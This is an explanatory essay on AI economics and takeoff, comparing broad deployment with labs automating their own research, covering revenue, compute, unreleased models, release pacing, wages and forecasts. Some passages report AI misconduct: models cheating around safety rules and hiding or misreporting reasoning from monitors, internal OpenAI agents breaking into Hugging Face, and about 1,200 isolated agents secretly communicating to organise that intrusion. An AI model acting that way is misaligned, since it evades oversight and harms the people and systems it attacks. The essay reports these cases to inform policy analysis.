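Broad value may still be on its way, since firms need years to reorganise around any major technology and office agents are new. Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025 but the equivalent for office work, Claude Cowork, only in January 2026. The prospectus reports that Cowork's adoption has outpaced that of the coding agent at the same age. If office work is a year behind programming, the $75 a month will soon look very low. But the adoption comparison favours Cowork, because Anthropic launched it to a far larger base of existing customers.

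The other reading is that the need to check AI's work and the tasks still left to people will keep limiting its value, even with more time. Programming would then be a special case, because its output is easy to check and almost all the work happens on a computer. Sales of AI tools would grow quickly until most programmers had them and then level off, while other office workers would keep paying small amounts for modest help. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even where the technology is ready.

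Revenue growth has begun to slow, which fits the second reading a little better. In August, You and Bye calculated that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Their point was that either growth would slow or AI would have transformed the economy by then, not that the tripling would continue. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue was then about $105 billion. Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The combined total therefore rose about 25% in three months. At that rate, revenue would grow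 2.4-fold in a year, compared with more than fourfold in 2025.

A few months are too short to draw conclusions from, because past growth has come in bursts, with a surge after ChatGPT, a slower year, and another surge after coding agents improved. You and Bye think the next surge could come from agents that handle large projects or general office work. They also point out that if models stopped improving, revenue would probably keep rising for a while as more firms adopted existing AI.

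Better evidence will come from office workers who don't program and from the industries that adopted AI first. If the benefits are only delayed, AI spending per office worker should climb steeply over the next year or two, and productivity in computing and publishing should grow faster than in the rest of the economy, even if models hardly improve. If the limit is checking AI's work and tasks that still need people, neither will happen until someone builds AI that firms can trust without reading everything it produces, or robots that can do the physical work. In that case, most of the value would still come from broad deployment, but the timing would depend on research, much of it inside AI labs.

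## How AI companies use models they have not released

A company can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it. Managers who expected most of their profit to come from customers using the model for ordinary work would release it quickly, while those who expected more from faster research might keep it internal. How AI companies use their best models is therefore some evidence of where they expect the profit to come from, although they could be wrong.

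### Customers or research

Suppose a company has four equal blocks of chips to assign for the next three months. It can use each block to serve customers, to run experiments or to run copies of its model as AI researchers. The table gives invented figures for the profit that each extra block would add.

| Use | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $100 million | $90 million | $80 million | $70 million |
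| Running experiments | $160 million | $120 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Running AI researchers | $140 million | $70 million | $30 million | $10 million |

The company earns the profit from customers this quarter. The research figures are its guess at later profit from getting ahead of its rivals, already reduced to account for the chance that the research yields no profit.

If the company gives all four blocks to customers, it earns $340 million. It does better by using two for experiments, one for AI researchers and one for customers. That brings in only $100 million now, but $520 million in expectation. (The table simplifies, because AI researchers are of little use without experiments to test their ideas.)

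If rivals copy new methods so quickly that a lead is worth half as much, the best plan for the same model is to give three blocks to customers and one to experiments. Two companies with equally good models can therefore reasonably make opposite choices if one expects to keep its lead for longer. A lead is also worth more to a company with many customers, since each of them may pay more for a better model. Sales can therefore make research more attractive, even though they compete with it for chips.

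### Where the compute goes

A lab spends only a small part of its research budget on the training runs that produce named models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of these runs with total research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies that had recently gone public.

| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
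|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one family of models, Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without Hailuo, the figure falls to about 12%.

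OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research more than half in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total, and other research used about 45%.

Anthropic spends more on compute for research than on compute for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the same six months. Each dollar of compute for customers therefore brought in more than $5 of revenue. Anthropic could apparently have earned more in the short run by moving chips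 from research to customers, unless it was already serving nearly everyone willing to pay its prices.

This doesn't necessarily support the lab-first view, because much of the research was for products that Anthropic would sell within months. Customers mostly pay for its newest models, so a large research budget is partly what it spends to keep those customers, much as a carmaker spends heavily on next year's model to keep selling cars.

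Better evidence for the lab-first view would be the amount of compute that AI researchers use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This is compute for running OpenAI's own models as they write code for its staff. Since a share can't be more than 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It might have risen from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean very different things. OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own.

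A lab might need only a small share of its computing power to run AI researchers that automate most of its research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, predicted that a leading company with automated research would use only 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is right, a lab could hand most of its research over to AI with little change in how it divides compute between research and customers, so someone tracking only that split would not notice.

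### How companies measure faster research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. The best-known figures are about code. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that a figure like this could mean either that AI wrote 80% of the lines or that it helped in some way with 80% of the coding. Even if AI wrote 80% of the lines, that doesn't show how much time anyone saved. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI starts adding 400 more, AI writes 80% of the code, but the programmer is as busy as before. Whether the lab gets more done depends on what the extra 400 lines are for.

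Anthropic has a more useful measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As a rough estimate, Benjamin Jones's formula for research with bottlenecks implies that research goes about 20% faster if researchers' pay makes up a third of a lab's costs and AI does 26% of their work for free. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and 26% is far from that.

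Staff surveys are a direct way to estimate how much time a model saves. In one, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. But people often misjudge their own speed, and surveys don't cover what happens after a researcher finishes a task. If four times as many experiments are ready to run and the lab has the same number of chips, most of the experiments have to wait.

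Usage records avoid some of these problems. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. By comparison, Anthropic's non-coding business users pay less than $75 a month on average. If customers would have bought the same computing, OpenAI was giving up a lot of sales to speed up its own staff.

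An agent's running time doesn't measure how much useful work it does. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents devoted very little of their output to high-level planning, which people still did. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. A more convincing detail is that fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions.

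Use has also grown quickly outside research. OpenAI reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of its coding agent rose 56-fold in its research department, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in legal. The company seems to be automating its office work at the same time as its research. This is consistent with the broad-deployment view, under which any firm with cheap access to AI would be expected to do the same.

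All these figures come from companies that sell the product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* notes. Cunningham and colleagues list more informative measures: how fast algorithms are improving inside each lab, how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A lab could publish these measures without revealing its methods, and they would help settle whether the research loop is close to sustaining itself.

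### Theorems from unreleased models

The clearest results from unreleased models so far are in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) published the proof with a computer-checked version. The result also settles other central conjectures, including one about how little space is needed to turn a needle around in any number of dimensions.

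The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), based on a proof from an internal Anthropic model. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length, and they had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. The paper's method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The paper also reduces the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network.

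These are major discoveries with almost no immediate commercial use. When searching a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent reduces the number of steps by a factor of 1,000,000^0.0008, or about 1%, and the method's extra complications could easily outweigh that saving. Later work may bring larger savings, or the ideas may prove useful elsewhere.

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The proof could save researchers from spending years on an algorithm that can't exist. Anthropic's decision to give the startup access is also an example of an unreleased model being used outside the company that built it.

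Nobody can charge for the use of a theorem, and the proofs are public, so most of any value they have will go to people outside the AI companies. The companies gained publicity, and probably some help with recruiting and raising money. They may not have spent much to get it. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes one Anthropic research run that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At the list price of the best public models, those tokens would cost about $1,250.

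Published theorems are also a poor sample of what unreleased models produce. A lab has good reason to announce a proof but keep secret a cheaper way to train its next model. If the same model found both, outsiders would see only the proof, which earned the company nothing, even if the training method was worth billions. The theorems show that unreleased models can solve some research problems that very good mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But they are weak evidence of how much that ability is worth inside a lab, where ideas are harder to check than proofs.

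### Why the leader might stop releasing

Mills (2026) says in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen because the leading company will have more to lose and less to gain from releasing a model.

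A fixed delay before release leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. Suppose a company releases each model four months after its researchers start using it. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the public is one doubling behind. If faster research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same delay leaves the public four doublings behind, with models that can only complete tasks one-sixteenth as long.

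Patel also thinks the delay will grow. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. This work takes staff and computing power away from the next model. Political risk could also discourage releases. Patel expects AI to begin fully automating some office jobs within a year or two, and a company might fear that each release would bring new demands for regulation, while internal research would attract much less attention.

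The company would also have less to gain from sales. If it believes that the first firm to build superintelligence will earn far more than anyone earns today, a few more months of revenue from the current model matter little. Anthropic has told investors something similar. On Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

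Withholding a model also keeps it away from competitors. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A follower can learn from a released model which ideas work and skip many of the experiments that the leader paid for. That should let followers spend a larger share of their research budget on final training runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share on these runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's, so there is little evidence that followers save much this way.

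However, some of the costs Patel describes should fall as AI improves. A model that can do AI research can probably also write misuse filters, test an interface and draft the documents for a cloud partner. Training a model to make good slides may also get cheaper. Automation seems less able to reduce the political problems or the danger of releasing a model that the company can't control.

### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

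Safety concerns may already be delaying releases. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

They said that models that learn by trial and error get better at finding ways to cheat, including ways around safety rules. They also said that the most advanced of these write down less of their reasoning, or give a misleading account of it, so people who monitor them see less of what they are doing. The sources were anonymous and the companies have published only part of the evidence, so it is hard to know how widely staff share these views.

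Patel accepts that a model might be too dangerous to release but thinks using it to build its successor would then be even more dangerous. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they might also miss it corrupting the next model's training data. This argument is persuasive for models with bad aims of their own but less so for misuse, because a model that follows every instruction could be disastrous in the hands of a terrorist and fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers. But the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 were internal to OpenAI, so keeping a model inside a company doesn't guarantee safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same.

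Some insiders suggest a compromise in which AI companies keep their best models to themselves and sell products made with them, for example in science or business. An AI company that used its model to search for drugs, instead of renting it to a laboratory, could patent what it found. It would then keep much more of the value of research than Erdil and Barnett assume, but it would also have to pay for trials, factories and a sales force, or share the profit with a firm that already had them. AI would still be deployed broadly, but the AI company would use the copies itself instead of renting them to other firms.

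### What keeps companies selling

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending has been growing fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion when it filed its prospectus. With no sales, that would pay for a little over three years of computing at the current rate, but only about 15 months if spending kept quadrupling every year.

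So Anthropic could afford to stop selling for a while if it thought the decisive advance was close, but not for long. It has also promised to spend far more money than it has. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), its success depends on getting enough chips. Lenders and chip suppliers are more willing to deal with a company whose sales are growing than with one that asks them to trust a model nobody outside can use.

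Investors might prefer the research and accept years of losses for a share in the first superintelligence, as they do for a biotechnology firm with one promising drug. But claims about a secret model are harder for them to check than quarterly sales. Shareholders also don't have the only say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance their financial interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

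Competition often forces a company to release a model sooner than it would like. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 partly because more training would have taken longer, and OpenAI was under market pressure to release something. The pressure is weaker when rivals are further behind. A company one month ahead has to sell nearly its best model or lose customers, while a company a year ahead can sell last year's model, still beat its rivals and keep the new one for research. Patel's prediction therefore applies best to a leader that is pulling away, and companies in an industry with three or four close competitors would probably keep releasing their new models.

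Companies also learn from their users, as the self-driving cars in Drexler's example learned from driving on roads. Customers find failures that internal tests miss and bring problems that researchers would not think to invent. This feedback is hard to replace for ordinary work, but it matters less for AI research, because a lab's own staff give its agents thousands of realistic research tasks a day. A company that stopped releasing models could therefore keep improving its automated researchers while falling behind at accounting or customer service, which would make it harder to return to the market later.

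### A waiting period before AI improves AI

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. For a set time after training a model, a company would not be allowed to use it to help develop a more capable one. Patel reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days at first and could become much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

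A fixed wait before using each new model would slow research much more during an intelligence explosion than in ordinary times. If a lab gets a better research model every four months, a 14-day wait makes each round about 12% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If automation had shortened the rounds to one month, a 90-day wait would make them four times as long. In practice the slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

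When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the computing used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This doesn't show that the other work was as valuable as what it replaced. But the computing stayed in research rather than going to customers, so a rule about one model may change what a lab studies more than how much research it does.

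A waiting period could also encourage companies to release new models, since selling a model is one of the few ways to profit from it before they can use it to build the next one. Patel's amendment would require a company to give the public access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. The released version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so rivals could not use it to build their own successors. Patel hopes the rule would reveal problems earlier, show governments what was coming and stop one company from gathering too much power in secret.

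Patel says labs should take the time to make a model safe, but under the amendment, each week of safety tests before release would also delay a company's research by a week. A company in a close race would therefore have a new reason to cut the tests short. A government might have to set the safety standard separately. It would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, or a lab could keep improving a model that had already met the 90-day requirement.

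In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but too weak without international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. Amodei doesn't want a pause, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

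Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its own two-week wait. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but they suggest investors didn't see the wait as a serious threat to the business. Waiting sixty or ninety days while rivals carried on would be a much larger sacrifice, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most pacing unless the whole industry takes part.

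## How fast and how visible the change would be

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to transformative. If the broad-deployment view is right, most people would notice takeoff years before economic growth exploded, because AI would already have changed their jobs. If the lab-first view is right, the fastest progress would happen inside a few companies, and most people might notice little until takeoff was nearly over.

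### What people would see first

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predict a takeoff that is "diffuse and salient", meaning that it would reach most industries and be hard to miss. Companies would build more computing hardware, new models would be able to do more tasks, and firms would automate one kind of work after another. The pace would depend on how fast companies could build datacentres and firms could reorganise. Growth would become explosive only after several disruptive waves of automation. Erdil and Barnett therefore advise people to plan for jobs to disappear over several years or even decades, rather than all at once.

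*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a very different sequence, centred on a fictional company called OpenBrain. In its account of mid-2025, people swap stories about AI assistants that bungle simple tasks, while coding and research agents begin to transform their professions "out of public focus".

Official statistics would give little warning of such a takeoff. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI would be improving ten times as fast as today about 17 months after a lab fully automates its research. A government would receive five or six quarterly growth figures in that time, and all of them might look ordinary, because AI labs employ few people and much of what they make is software for their own use. Outsiders would notice the datacentres and their electricity use, but couldn't tell whether the AI copies running in them were serving customers or designing the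 next model.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the best explanation of how AI could seem unimpressive at work shortly before a takeoff. Patel is answering a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of approaching superintelligence. He agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem, but it can't replace his video editor. Patel expects AI to become very good at AI research first, because a computer can check many of the results. Automated AI researchers could then make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would be much better at ordinary jobs too.

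GPT-3 came out in 2020, so Patel's scenario would require AI to progress about six times as fast as it has since then. That is slightly above the fivefold limit that Erdil and Barnett's elasticity implies for a lab that can't run more experiments. The elasticity is uncertain and labs keep adding chips, so the limit doesn't rule out the scenario. But defenders of the broad-deployment view can fairly reply that much of the progress since GPT-3 came from more hardware and data, which faster research in a lab would not automatically provide.

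Patel's partial answer about data draws on a study that Patel helped fund. It compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and artificially generate text, which automated researchers could also do. They would find it harder to generate data about how a particular hospital schedules its operations.

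### Fast research and slow adoption

A lab could also make rapid progress while the rest of the economy was slow to use the results. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham argues that slow adoption would not hold growth back for long. Cunningham defines AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that can do every task any person can, including physical tasks through a robot. Cunningham's example starts with 100 million of these AI workers, and their number doubles every year.

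Potential output is what the economy could produce if firms made full use of AI. In the example, it soon doubles every year as well. Firms adopt AI slowly. Each year they close about 3.4% of the gap between actual and potential output, so closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years.

Cunningham measures the gap in units of output, but it could also be measured in doublings. An economy that produces 1 but could produce 32 is five doublings behind, and firms might close 3.4% of that gap each year. The table compares the two versions.

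| Years | Potential output | Actual output, gap measured in output | Actual output, gap counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 17.6 | 2.2 |

Growth in the first year is almost normal in both versions, but by the fifth year it is about 55% in Cunningham's version and 12% in the other. Cunningham's version is more realistic if firms can skip several generations of AI and buy the latest, as a new company might, while the other is more realistic if a firm has to reorganise around each improvement before it can use the next.

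Both versions assume that potential output doubles every year, which would require enormous numbers of capable robots. If potential output grew by 30% a year instead, actual output would take about nine years to double even in Cunningham's version. Research could then move rapidly for several years while the economy grew at a fairly ordinary rate.

Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, raises a different objection in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Most economic studies of AI estimate how much more firms could produce, but few examine what people would want the extra output for. Her examples are Anthropic's scenarios for economic growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. The 15.4% scenario includes 12% unemployment, and 18% among people who do cognitive work. By comparison, the spread of broadband internet added about one percentage point to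 American growth in the late 1990s.

This is a good argument against expecting growth of 15% from cheaper versions of today's office work, since people don't need ten times as many insurance quotes. The argument is weaker if AI can also build homes or care for elderly people, because many people want more of those things than they can afford. Unemployment would weaken demand further, unless governments or owners of AI passed some of their income on to people who had lost theirs.

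### Why pay could fall before jobs disappear

The effects of AI might first appear in wages, according to *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. The essay distinguishes competence, which is how well a worker does particular tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is how well workers combine their efforts in a large organisation. Most AI tests measure the competence of one agent working alone, but firms need both.

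*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the essay, illustrates this with an economy of 14 people. Six are good at coding and bad at writing, six are the reverse, and two are bad at both but help the others work together. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill holds back the whole job, while a balanced team of coders and writers has a competence of 5. A group of people can therefore outperform copies of an AI that all have the same weaknesses, even if the AI is better than the average person.

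Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. If c is the average coordination of its workers, the size that gives the most output per worker is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At a coordination of 0.78, the average for the 14 people, the best size is about seven workers. It rises to 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99. Above one, there is no best size, and every extra worker makes the others more productive. A steady improvement in AI coordination could therefore change the economy suddenly, with one huge AI firm replacing many small ones in any market large enough to buy what it produced.

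Imas and colleagues first add AI that matches the average person in both abilities, which they call "minimal AGI", a lower standard than the usual meaning of AGI. All 14 people keep their jobs, but the pay of coders and writers falls by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' pay falls by 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. Pay falls because firms can now copy a worker for the price of the computing, which makes human skill less scarce. On the paper's numbers, the price of what the firms sell also falls by about a third, so a coder could buy about as much of it as before, but less of anything that AI had not made cheaper, such as land.

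If AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordination, coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. People still have work, but at about a tenth of a coder's original pay. Imas concludes that AI's effects will probably show up in wages before they show up in employment or market structure.

That order depends partly on the lowest wage people will accept. In this example they will work for as little as 0.25, so wages can fall a long way before anybody leaves. When Imas and colleagues raise the minimum to 1, the way jobs disappear depends on how AI improves. If AI slowly gets better at tasks, firms that also employ people replace their coders and writers gradually. If AI gets better at coordination, firms made up entirely of AI eventually undercut those that employ people, and all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once, at a coordination of about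 0.85, well below the threshold of 1. Unemployment might therefore be the first sign of change in countries with high minimum wages or generous benefits.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, with numbers chosen for illustration. They have stronger evidence that coordination is lagging. In tests they cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, often because agents misunderstood one another or lost information when handing work over. But they also describe about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026, exchanged 70,000 messages and organised the intrusion into Hugging Face. They count this as a coordination failure because the agents should have been doing their assigned tasks, but it also shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale.

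Coordination matters for the lab-first view too because, as Trammell argues, a lab's AI researchers would have to divide up their work. Months before a large AI firm appeared in any other industry, an AI company could discover that its agents had learned to do this.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2026, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mainly debated whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance at about 20% at one point and 10–20% at another, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

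Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself through many rounds without more hardware or real-world data. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be very confident that it could. Kokotajlo thought a lab was slightly more likely than not to automate all of its AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. They agreed that even Erdil's figure was high enough for governments to need a plan.

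Patel's forecast changed greatly within a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was cautious about the near future, partly because labs were still teaching models skills one at a time, such as using a web browser. Patel reasoned that this would be pointless if AI could soon learn on the job as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

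Mathematics was a major reason for the change. An OpenAI model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. Critics point out that AI is much better at proving things than at asking new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where labs care mainly about whether a method works. But someone has to decide what counts as working, and METR found that models were poor at designing evaluations. The comparison with mathematics is therefore more persuasive as evidence that AI can make training cheaper than as evidence that it can make AI better at jobs that are hard to test.

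The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. When it was published in April 2025, the most likely year for AGI in those forecasts was 2027, but the median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

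Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

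Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

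The main reason Lifland and colleagues gave was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. From this, they calculate that the use of AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Such a surprise is a reason to doubt the old forecasts and to check the new measurement. If the overall speed-up were only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation would give an AI effect of about 1.2.

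The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records on other subjects) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their answers assume that this will happen this century.

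| Forecaster in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo, November | The same | Above 50% |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |
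| Experts on the institute's panel, April and May | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, April and May | The same | Median of 2047 |

The definitions differ, but not enough to explain the gap of about 20 years between the panel's forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn. However, a good record of forecasting 18 months of technical progress is only modest evidence about when AI will be able to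 do every office job.

Forecasts of economic growth differ even more. Cunningham describes an earlier survey by the same institute that asked experts to imagine AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected growth between 2025 and 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow AI progress. Cunningham finds this hard to reconcile with standard economic models. The experts may have been thinking of regulation and slow adoption, but the earlier table shows that these would have to hold output very far below its potential to explain the forecast.

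### Public opinion

Erdil and Barnett predicted in March 2025 that public opinion would change profoundly before AI caused explosive growth or greatly extended human life. By autumn 2026, the American public was worried. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

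The timing fits Erdil and Barnett's prediction, but they expected opinion to change because automation had put large numbers of people out of work, and American unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026. People may be reacting to what they expect AI to do, or to its other effects. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates campaigned on children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on datacentres, as well as on job losses. A single poll also can't show how much opinion has changed since March 2025.

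Worried voters could also slow broad deployment by supporting limits on AI before it replaced many workers. Limits on products sold to the public would do much less to slow research inside labs.

### How much warning governments would get

If the broad-deployment view is right, governments could learn about takeoff from ordinary statistics and still have years to respond. In Imas and colleagues' model, wages could fall a long way while the unemployment rate stayed the same, which suggests that governments should watch pay in exposed occupations as well as employment.

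If the lab-first view is right, those statistics would show the change too late, and governments would need information from inside the labs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner discusses why automated AI research is a major source of strategic surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down, and a new law can take longer than that to pass.

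A defender of the broad-deployment view could reply that AI research has not been secret so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on it, and METR has studied Anthropic from the inside. But the companies chose to allow this, and they could stop when the information became more valuable to rivals.

### Job losses and income support

Gradual job losses would give people time to organise and demand help before they lost much of their economic influence. But workers might blame a slow fall in pay on immigration, trade or their own employer. Sudden losses would be easier to attribute to AI, though the government would have to pay for a response just as tax revenue from wages was falling.

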